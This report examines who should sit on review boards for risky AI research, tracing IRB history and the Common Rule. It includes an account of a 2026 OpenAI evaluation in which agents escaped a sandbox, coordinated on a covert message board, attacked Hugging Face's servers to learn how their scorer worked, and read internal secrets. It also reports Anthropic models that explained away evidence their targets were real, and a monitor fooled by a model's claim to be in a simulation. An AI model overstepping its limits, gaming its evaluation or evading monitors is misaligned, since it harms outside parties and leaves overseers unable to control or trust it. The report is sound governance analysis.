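# Who should sit on the bodies that review risky AI research

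## What is a research review board, and which AI experiments might need one?

A research review board is a group that examines a proposed study before it begins and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Rules require researchers to submit their studies for review, though in some places they do so voluntarily. In the United States, the usual example is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human participants under federal rules. In Britain and elsewhere, such boards are generally called research ethics committees. AI research has few such boards. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly decide for themselves whether to run hazardous experiments. One of them, OpenAI, ran a security test that failed in July 2026.

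Most of the evidence on how to staff a review board comes from IRBs, so this section starts with what an IRB does.

### One study, from protocol to yearly check

In a hypothetical study, a sleep researcher at an American university uses a federal grant to test whether an AI chatbot can coach people out of chronic insomnia. Two hundred adults will talk to the chatbot every evening for eight weeks. It will advise some of them to spend fewer hours in bed, which tends to make people drowsy before it helps.

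The researcher writes a protocol covering the study's purpose, the procedures, the people to recruit, the foreseeable harms and the consent form. The IRB then decides what level of review the study needs. Some low-risk work, such as anonymous surveys, qualifies for an exemption, a rule that frees a class of research from review by the board. Other work can go to the chair or one experienced member instead of the full board if it is on an official list and carries no more risk than daily life or a routine medical check. That reviewer can approve the study but cannot reject it. Participants in the insomnia study may drive while drowsy, so suppose it goes to the full board.

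More than half the board's members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. They work through the criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The researcher must have kept risks to participants low, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits. Participants must be chosen fairly and give informed consent. Where appropriate, someone must monitor the incoming data for signs of harm and protect participants' privacy. The board then approves the study, requires modifications or disapproves it. Here it would probably require modifications, such as excluding professional drivers and having a clinician read any conversation in which a participant sounds desperate. If the board disapproved the study, it would have to give the researcher written reasons and a chance to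 respond.

The power to require changes can be considerable. Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, describe a researcher who was notoriously casual about consent. His IRB insisted that one of its members be in the room every time he obtained it. The delays mounted, and he left the institution within months.

University officials can reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. The board reviews a running study at least once a year, and more often if the risk calls for it, though yearly reviews usually end when only data analysis remains. The researcher must get the board's approval before making any change, unless participants face an immediate hazard. The board can send someone to observe the study, and it can suspend or end its approval if the researcher breaks its conditions or if participants come to unexpected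 serious harm. This power to halt an experiment, rather than only advise or warn, is stop authority.

### Where IRBs came from

The first version was narrower and had no such power. In November 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted a policy for its new research hospital, the Clinical Center. The text is preserved with the NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953). Investigators remained responsible for ordinary projects, and only procedures that were nonstandard or "unusually hazardous" needed group consideration beforehand. A committee in each institute could recommend approval, disapproval or referral to a Clinical Research Committee, which could call in outsiders with more knowledge of the problem. The committees only advised the directors, who made the decisions. However,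 an investigator could not skip review by citing published reports that others had used the same technique without known harm. Norman Goldfarb, reviewing Stark's *Behind Closed Doors*, a history of IRBs, calls the Clinical Research Committee the first ethics review board.

Prior review spread beyond NIH's own hospital through its funding. On February 8, 1966, the US Surgeon General announced that the Public Health Service, NIH's parent body, would fund clinical research on human beings only if the applicant's institution explained how it would arrange prior review of the investigator's judgment. The Public Health Service's *Surgeon General's Directives* called for review by "a committee of his institutional associates", meaning the investigator's colleagues.

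A few months later Henry Beecher, an anesthetist at Harvard, published the paper that people now associate with the birth of research ethics. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had rejected an earlier version, according to *Public Health Classics*, and *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed the paper with 22 examples from prominent institutions. In each, as Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher* (2017) recounts, Beecher judged that investigators had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, or without any consent. In another scandal of the decade, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital had given cancer cells to senile and debilitated patients.

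Edgar and Rothman think NIH officials moved early to keep Congress from cutting research funds, and that they chose local committees as the least intrusive way to calm the public. The designers also had some trust in local committees because they expected IRBs to sit in university teaching hospitals, where loyalty to good science would outweigh loyalty to the institution's finances.

In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see what the disease did when untreated. Many of the men did not know their diagnosis. Penicillin proved effective in 1945, but the researchers neither told the men nor treated them, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. The journalist Jean Heller exposed the study in 1972, though *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant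 Historical Events* reports that the researchers had already been publishing updates in a medical journal. Other doctors had been able to read about the study for decades, and it had continued anyway, which is a fair argument for making someone responsible for questioning research before it starts.

The health department issued comprehensive regulations on May 30, 1974, and Congress passed the National Research Act that July. The act created a national commission to recommend ethical principles, as *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice, as listed in the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). Roughly, researchers should get consent, weigh harm against benefit, and not put the risks on one group for the good of another.

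In 1991 the health department and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation on this basis, the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A). It sets the membership, powers and review criteria of IRBs. Boards designed to review medical research also came to review social science. The rule stayed virtually unchanged until it was revised in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The revision dealt largely with research on stored data and tissue samples. Lawyers call the revised version the 2018 Common Rule, although institutions had until January 21, 2019, to comply.

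### Who sits on the board, and what it may weigh

Two provisions of the Common Rule matter most for anyone who wants to copy it. Section 46.107 covers membership:

- The board has at least five members, of varying backgrounds.
- At least one member's primary concerns are in scientific areas, and at least one member's are in nonscientific areas.
- At least one member has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who has one.
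- A member with a conflicting interest in a project takes no part in reviewing it, except to provide information that the board requests.
- The board may invite people with competence in special areas to help, but they may not vote.

The section also calls for enough collective experience, expertise and diversity to earn respect for the board's advice. That standard is general, and the section sets few requirements that can be counted. It doesn't bar one person from being both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member, so four employees and one local minister could make up a lawful board. The nonscientist could also be the hospital's own lawyer, and the unaffiliated member could be a leading scientist from another university. "Unaffiliated" therefore doesn't mean "lay," though people who argue about boards often confuse the two.

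Section 46.111(a)(2) requires the board to find that risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. The board must not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among these risks, because the rule puts them outside the board's responsibility. The rule's only example is a study's possible influence on public policy.

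The public-policy example suggests the drafters worried that a board might refuse a study because it disliked where the findings might lead. The rule is a sensible limit for a survey on welfare or policing. But it lets an IRB count the value of new knowledge in a study's favor without weighing the harm that others might do with it. If the main danger of an experiment is that somebody will copy it, an IRB that follows the rule has to ignore that danger.

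An IRB would also miss some AI risks that this clause doesn't exclude. Suppose an AI system gets out of a test and wrecks a stranger's server. The clause doesn't apply, because the harm comes from an accident during the research and not from applying knowledge gained from it. The IRB would miss it because its approval criteria concern risks to subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom the investigator obtains information by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or tissue samples the investigator uses. The server's owner fits neither description. The reporting duties do extend to people outside the study, since they cover unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", but they apply only after a problem has happened.

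### Four kinds of AI experiment

In this report, a risky AI experiment is one that trains, tests or runs an AI system for research in a way that could seriously harm people outside the project. At least four kinds of work might need review before they begin, and each could harm different people.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful. For example, a company might put a model on an isolated practice network and ask it to break into another machine and steal a file. Testers often weaken the model's usual safeguards first, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The risk to outsiders is small as long as the network stays isolated. If the isolation fails, the loss falls on the owners of the machines the model reaches, who didn't know about the test and so couldn't consent to it.

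Researchers also deliberately train models to have a harmful trait so they can study it. For example, a team might train a model to write sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case the model inserts a security hole. The team then checks whether ordinary safety training removes this behavior. The aim is protective and the finding could be valuable, but the model endangers anyone who later runs it by mistake, either because a copy leaked or because a colleague confused it with a clean one. Publishing the method creates a second danger, which does clearly fall under the clause on long-range effects.

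It is much harder to say who is at risk when AI systems run AI research. A company might leave a group of AI agents alone for a weekend to propose changes to its training methods, test them and keep whatever scores best. Any one trial is probably harmless, but an unnoticed flaw could pass into the next model and reach its users, or capabilities could grow faster than people can check them, putting the general public at risk. The IRB procedure also fits badly, because an IRB approves a protocol and expects to hear about changes before they happen, whereas these agents write their own protocols as they go. A board could realistically approve only limits on how much computing power the agents get, what they can connect to, and when a person has to check their work.

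The fourth kind is the trial of AI on people, such as the insomnia study, in which the participants bear most of the risk. IRBs exist to protect such participants, but the rules don't cover every trial. The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so it may not cover a trial that a company pays for itself. Other rules can fill this gap. Edgar and Rothman noted in 1995 that many states required review regardless of who paid, and that the Food and Drug Administration required it for new drugs and medical devices. A classroom test of an AI tutor might be exempt from the Common Rule as a normal educational practice, provided it was unlikely to set pupils back. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open question whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable data to develop AI applications.

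The definition of research could also matter a great deal to a company. The Common Rule defines it as systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Edgar and Rothman give the example of a surgeon who burns part of the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. If he says he has no interest in general knowledge and simply thinks this is the best treatment, he doesn't have to go to an IRB. A developer could likewise describe a hazardous training run as product development. Under the NIH policy of 1953, whether a procedure needed review depended on how dangerous and how unusual it was, which is probably a better test for AI.

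### Review, audit, release and advice

Companies work with several other bodies that can look like a review board from outside. In the sealed-network test, a review board sees the test while it is still a plan and can refuse it. An external auditor, which checks whether a company's controls work and whether staff follow them, usually arrives once those controls are in place. It might discover in March that the network had an open connection in January. A release committee decides whether a finished model goes to customers. That decision can come months after the most hazardous experiments, and some of the models in those experiments were never meant for customers. An advisory ethics board can comment at any stage, but management can proceed against its advice.

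A review body's name doesn't reliably show which of these a company has. It is more useful to ask whether the body sees the plan before work starts and what happens if it rejects the plan. *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (Jordan, 2021) found that few institutions that published AI principles both proposed review boards and described how they would operate. In Jordan's view, proposals for AI review boards had borrowed the idea of the IRB without the legal authority that makes IRBs effective.

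The NIH committees of 1953 could also only advise. Outside NIH, prior review became binding when the Surgeon General made it a condition of grants in 1966, and later regulations gave the committees a veto that their institutions cannot overrule. Frontier AI companies fund most of their research from revenue and investors' money, so a threat to withhold federal grants would have little effect on them.

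## Who could have stopped OpenAI's failed security test in 2026?

OpenAI's own staff had at least two clear chances to stop the test. On June 27, 2026, they traced a security alert to the test but let it continue. On July 7, after a more serious security incident, the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Four days later, AI agents in those evaluations broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

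The test was a dangerous-capability evaluation called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. As is common in such tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it ran the models in an environment it believed was sealed. Most of the agents involved ran on a research prototype the company never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service the environment relied on, then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

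The main sources for what people decided are two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, a technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, the company identifies teams and roles but no individuals.

### From the first signs to disclosure

The first signs appeared during training, weeks before the security test failed. In May, agents working on ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, were blocked from getting the files they needed from the internet. They looked for ways around the block, and some began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, which became an unplanned message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. That team was in the best position to warn whoever ran the security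 tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that engineers did not understand until July the wider significance of what they had seen.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. People at OpenAI now knew that agents in a hacking test were active outside their assigned targets. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". It is unclear from this wording whether they could have stopped the run themselves or whether someone else made the decision. The agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before and kept using them for another week.

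Late on July 4 the service failed under the load. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found that an unauthorized user had lasting access to the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. But OpenAI wrote that the message board was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response, even though responders had traced it eight days earlier. Those leaders probably had more authority than anyone else involved, but they knew less about the agents than the on-call staff had known in June. The evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI doesn't identify who approved the restart.

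Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible about a week after the breach, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

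That discovery began on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, when a monitoring tool flagged odd use of credentials inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems. On July 20, staff matched credentials the agents had collected with ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the company. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

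### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It now also requires software to monitor a model's written reasoning during training and evaluations if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The software pages researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

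On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule requires staff to pause a run after an alert in the most severe class unless they can show that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if staff had put it in that class, which is far from certain given how they judged it at the time.

On July 19, if the alert had paged someone at once, the same rule would have called for a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. However, responders didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they wouldn't have known which run to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and to end them automatically if no one answers a page.

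The company also shut down the prototype and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says its existing safety bodies, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the board-level Safety and Security Committee, reviewed the repairs. It does not say that they approved the evaluation beforehand.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior: two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

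The investigators trace much of this to tasks that had no valid solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to produce the hidden string without solving the task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

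METR's report is good evidence about why the agents acted as they did, but much weaker evidence about the people involved. OpenAI set the study period as June 26 to July 13, which excludes what staff saw in May. The June 27 alert fell within that period, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The agreed scope also left out how well the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. No outsider has yet publicly tested OpenAI's account of the June and July decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, which may reveal more.

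### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organizations' systems. In one incident, a model published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, as soon as staff found suspicious records.

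These models didn't have to break out to reach the internet. They had been told in their prompts that they had no access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the evaluations, had left the connection open, and neither company noticed. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. A model had broken into somebody's systems in January, and nobody could have used stop authority because nobody knew about the break-in until about seven months later.

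Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

### What a prior review would have asked

The table lists questions a review board might reasonably have asked if it had examined the ExploitGym plan before the first run, and again before the restart on July 7.

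| Question | Situation at OpenAI in summer 2026 | Would a better answer have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards are off, and does each need to be? | Hacking filters, the usual instructions to the model and automatic review of risky actions were all off | Possibly |
| Who watches the run? | Security tools watched the network, but no software monitored the models' reasoning | Probably |
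| What triggers a stop? | On-call staff advised against stopping after a real alert | Very likely, on June 27 |
| Who approves a restart, and what must they know? | Evaluations resumed while the leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board | Very likely, on July 7 |
| Can the tasks be solved? | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Possibly |
| Has someone checked the isolation? | OpenAI had tested it | Probably not at OpenAI, but yes at Anthropic |

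The hacking filters had to be off because they would have blocked the test. It is less obvious that the model also had to run without the instructions OpenAI gives it in its products. In an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that its ChatGPT setup and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A board could have asked what the company would lose by keeping them. Keeping them might have made the test a less accurate measure of what the model can do at its worst, and a board would have had to weigh that. It would also have wanted to read the prompt, which Forlini notes OpenAI left out of its report.

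OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because spotting a problem in one record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed its worst incident because the monitor accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. On June 27, a working alert did reach people, who investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

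The unsolved tasks are harder to judge. They made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so dropping them might have removed most of the motive. But a company uses unsolved tasks to learn when a new model can do something the last one couldn't. A board could more sensibly have asked OpenAI to let agents report a broken task and stop. OpenAI now trains its models to do this.

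The rules on stopping and restarting look like the most valuable part, because they wouldn't have required anyone to predict how the agents would escape. A careful outsider could have written "Stop if an agent attacks any system outside its assigned target" in April, and that rule would have covered what happened on June 27.

### The case against relying on a board

OpenAI had tested its environment, and even the company that made the software did not know about the flaws the agents used. If a board had asked about isolation, OpenAI would have honestly reassured it, and even a board full of security experts might well have approved the plan. The failures happened while the experiment was running. The first breach of Hugging Face came four days after the restart, when a board that meets monthly would most likely have been between meetings.

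A review board that examined only hazardous experiments would also have missed the agents first building their message board, which happened during routine training, on tasks that nobody would have sent to a committee. A checklist doesn't cover every case either. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, so anyone checking for an open connection would have found nothing wrong.

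These are good reasons to expect little from a board that reads a plan once, but they are weaker objections to a board that sets conditions and has someone on call to enforce them. By the standard of a university IRB, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover found on July 5 as an unexpected problem and get new approval before the restart, which it had two days to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare rules of this kind to trading halts, which stock exchanges define in advance so that nobody has to invent one in a panic. They also argue that the authority to stop work is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

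Even so, stopping on June 27 would only have given OpenAI more time. The prototype had learned its behavior in training and might have repeated it in the next run. The pause would have helped only if someone had used it to connect the alert with what the other team saw in May. A board could have demanded that, but so could OpenAI's own managers.

### What safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a set threshold. Most of the obligations in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* apply at release. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability must have adequate safeguards before deployment, but only one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. On this wording, a High-level prototype that the company never plans to release could go through its most hazardous tests without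 triggering the requirement. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which allows a review but doesn't require one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI began preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* after the incident.

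Other companies' frameworks were not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers couldn't tell who made the final decision or who could veto it. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

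Laws have started to address how companies use AI internally, but mainly by requiring reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address that use. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the two laws call for quarterly summaries and incident reports but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Neither duty requires a company to submit the plan of an experiment for approval. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies disclose more about the models they use internally, including how they govern them. But a prototype still being tested may not count as deployed.

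Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. But Kwon and Casper read the accompanying Code of Practice as requiring reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life.

The closest thing to a prior review is a set of practices that Anthropic published on August 31. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the tasks are solvable, state in the prompt what is off limits, and monitor the run live. Anthropic says it follows the same practices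 itself. They cover most of the questions in the table, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

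## Do board members understand the research they review?

Board members often understand the research only in part. Most IRBs seem to know enough about the kinds of study they usually see, but they struggle with unfamiliar subjects. Boards can also disagree widely about how dangerous the same study is.

A board reviewing the insomnia trial, in which a chatbot advises people to spend less time in bed, might have no member who knows about sleep medicine. It might have nobody who can tell whether eight weeks and 200 people are enough to show that the chatbot works. Or it might have a sleep doctor and a statistician who still can't say how many participants are likely to crash a car. Critics of IRBs make all three complaints, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

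### Knowledge of the field, the method and the risk

The evidence is mixed on whether boards lack expertise in the fields they review. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) gathered 38 studies, 21 of which dealt with scientific expertise. Only a minority found that boards lacked the expertise for their work in general, but many reported problems with less familiar subjects, such as data science, neuroscience and the social sciences. The historian Zachary Schrag has made a similar complaint about how boards review social science.

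In a US survey of IRB chairs, *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, 27 of the 130 respondents whose boards reviewed neurological trials said their boards had no member with expertise in neurological diseases. Those boards could still have invited a neurologist, so they didn't necessarily review the trials badly.

A study's methods matter because the Common Rule requires boards to weigh its risks against the importance of the knowledge it may produce. A badly designed study may produce none, which makes even a small risk hard to justify. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance materials of 35 US institutions for words connected with 15 aspects of scientific merit. Almost all the materials mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias, such as keeping participants from knowing which treatment they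 are getting. Only 10% mentioned anything related to confounders, which are outside factors that could explain a result, such as insomnia patients giving up coffee during the trial.

The search used a lenient standard, counting even a single mention. But it measured what institutions write down, and a statistician on the board can spot a confounder without written guidance. Shum and colleagues cite earlier interviews that provide more direct evidence. Some IRB members admitted that they ignored scientific merit, and others said they didn't feel qualified to judge it.

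The complaint about risk is the most serious one for AI, and the evidence for it is fairly good. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews. In half of the reviews, they didn't compare risks and benefits, although the Common Rule requires it. Some members may have made the comparison privately before the meeting. Still, the panels seem to have put more effort into improving the wording of forms than into estimating probabilities, which is much harder.

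Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions for about two hours each. *IRB Members in Their Own Words* reprints some of their comments from Klitzman's book *The Ethics Police?*. One interviewee's board sorted side effects into categories such as "likely" and "rare but serious". The interviewee took "likely" to mean about 20%, but thought it should mean 50 or 60%. Members of the same board who read the word differently could agree on a consent form without agreeing on how likely the side effects are.

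### The same study before many boards

Researchers have also compared how different boards handle the same study. *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (2003), by McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, surveyed 42 American centers in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied. Their IRBs rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review, the short route for low-risk work, and 24 sent it to the full board. Ten didn't require the agreement of the children taking part.

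Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted the same protocol to 12 British research ethics committees whose members didn't know their decisions would be compared (*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, 2016). Trace and Kolstoe analyzed two exercises in which England's Health Research Authority sent a real application to many of its committees (*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, 2017).

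| Study under review | Boards | How they split |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics of cystic fibrosis (McWilliams and colleagues) | 31 | 7 expedited reviews, 24 full reviews |
| Whether to feed premature babies during blood transfusions (Gale and colleagues) | 12 | 9 approvals, 3 refusals |
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections (Trace and Kolstoe) | 15 | 9 provisional opinions, 6 unfavourable |
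| A sleeping box for babies who share a bed with a parent (Trace and Kolstoe) | 20 | 15 provisional opinions, 5 unfavourable |

These splits don't all have the same cause. The three committees that refused the trial on premature babies objected to its opt-out rule, which would enroll babies unless their parents declined. They had the same facts as the other nine committees but disagreed with them about what counts as consent, so a specialist in newborn medicine couldn't have settled the question.

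Some boards rated the cystic fibrosis study minimal-risk and others rated it high-risk. Local conditions may explain some of the disagreement, but several boards had probably misjudged the study. About half raised concerns about its genetic aspects, which suggests that they were uneasy about the subject itself.

The herbal medicine exercise falls somewhere in between. The 15 committees raised 130 themes, and more than half agreed on only eight. Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees refused the study while others only asked for changes. Two-thirds of the committees commented on side effects or on the infection getting worse, which the researchers had tried to address in their documents. Committees can normally question the researchers but couldn't in this exercise, so a short conversation might have removed some of the disagreement.

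*Institutional Review Board Assessment* argues that some variation between boards is to be expected, given their small size and the kind of ethical problems they face. That is a fair defense when boards disagree about values, but a weaker one when they disagree about how likely a study is to hurt someone.

None of these comparisons shows which boards were right, because nobody checked their verdicts against what later happened to participants. Agreement between boards wouldn't prove that they understood a study either, because they could all have missed the same danger.

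### How boards decide when they don't know

The sociologist Laura Stark watched three IRBs at work and found that their decisions depended partly on whose claim to knowledge the other members found most persuasive. She calls such claims "warrants". On a technical point, one member can in effect decide for the whole board. Deferring to the colleague who knows most is often sensible, but the others then have little chance of catching that person's mistakes. The minutes make this harder to see because they present the decision as the whole board's.

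Boards also rely on their own past rulings. Stark interviewed IRB chairs at major research universities and found that members spot new problems somewhat idiosyncratically, work out a remedy with help from whoever seems expert, and apply that remedy to later studies that look similar. She compares this to reasoning by analogy in Anglo-American law. This practice helps a board stay consistent, and it helps explain why two competent boards can come to decide differently. In *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) likewise traced differences between boards to their institutions' histories and to the personalities of chairs and outspoken members.

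Precedent is a poor guide for reviewing frontier AI research. A board that approved a hacking test last year would be inclined to approve the same test this year, with the same network and staff. But the model would be new, and it might be able to break out of a network that had contained the old one.

When members can't judge the study, they may judge the researcher instead. One of Klitzman's interviewees worried about whether high-risk studies were truly safe but said the board had "to trust the investigator". *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* reports that reviewers in Britain pay attention to how researchers answer questions and whether they admit mistakes, and worry less about procedural details once they trust the researchers. It also cites Stark's finding that American boards, which worked from documents, thought better of researchers whose paperwork was tidy.

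These are reasonable ways to find out whether a researcher is careless or dishonest. They are much less useful when the researcher is honestly mistaken, as OpenAI's staff were about how isolated their test was.

### What happened when AI reached the boards

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes how ethics committees were coping with AI research before chatbots were widely used. The institute, a British research body, held workshops in 2021 with 42 people from public and private AI and data science institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It reported that committees often lacked both technical knowledge of AI and knowledge of the field in which researchers were applying it. Members were mostly unpaid and short of time.

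The participants' examples were mainly about personal data. For instance, some committees exempted projects that used anonymized data, but it takes expertise to tell whether someone could identify the people in the data by matching it with another dataset. A committee without that expertise might exempt projects that it should have examined.

More recent evidence, though limited, suggests the same. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 25 members and staff of ten health research committees in Tanzania. Only one of the 15 members interviewed was an information technologist. The head of one committee's office said staff could check that forms were complete but could not assess whether an algorithm was fair or biased. Another said it was nearly impossible to monitor AI studies after approval. These committees are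 short of money and staff for all their work, not only AI reviews, and the interviews ended in mid-2024, so the findings may not apply to a rich American hospital in late 2026.

Incomplete disclosure is a problem even at rich hospitals, and expertise alone won't fix it. Donella Comeau, vice chair of the IRB at Mass General Brigham in Boston, told a conference in December 2023 that boards often didn't get complete disclosures about AI, partly because companies wanted to protect proprietary information. Report on Research Compliance (2024), which covered the talk, also quotes her saying that boards mostly treated AI research like any other research.

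The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried giving reviewers a list of questions about AI. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes a board's use of the list on a study of a blood test for lung cancer. The names of the sponsor and the project both included "AI", but the protocol didn't explain whether the test involved machine learning. After several rounds of questions, the board learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site.

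The questions brought out something the protocol had left unclear, which is a modest success for reviewers who weren't AI specialists. But that task is very different from judging whether a model can escape from a test. All these boards reviewed AI that might harm patients or expose their data, so their record is weak evidence of how they would handle a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Remedies and what they cost

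The simplest remedy is to invite a specialist. Cornell University's chief information security officer regularly attends its IRB meetings. IRB administrator Vanessa McCaffery called this arrangement "really critical". Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts helped when boards used them, but that little is known about how often boards do.

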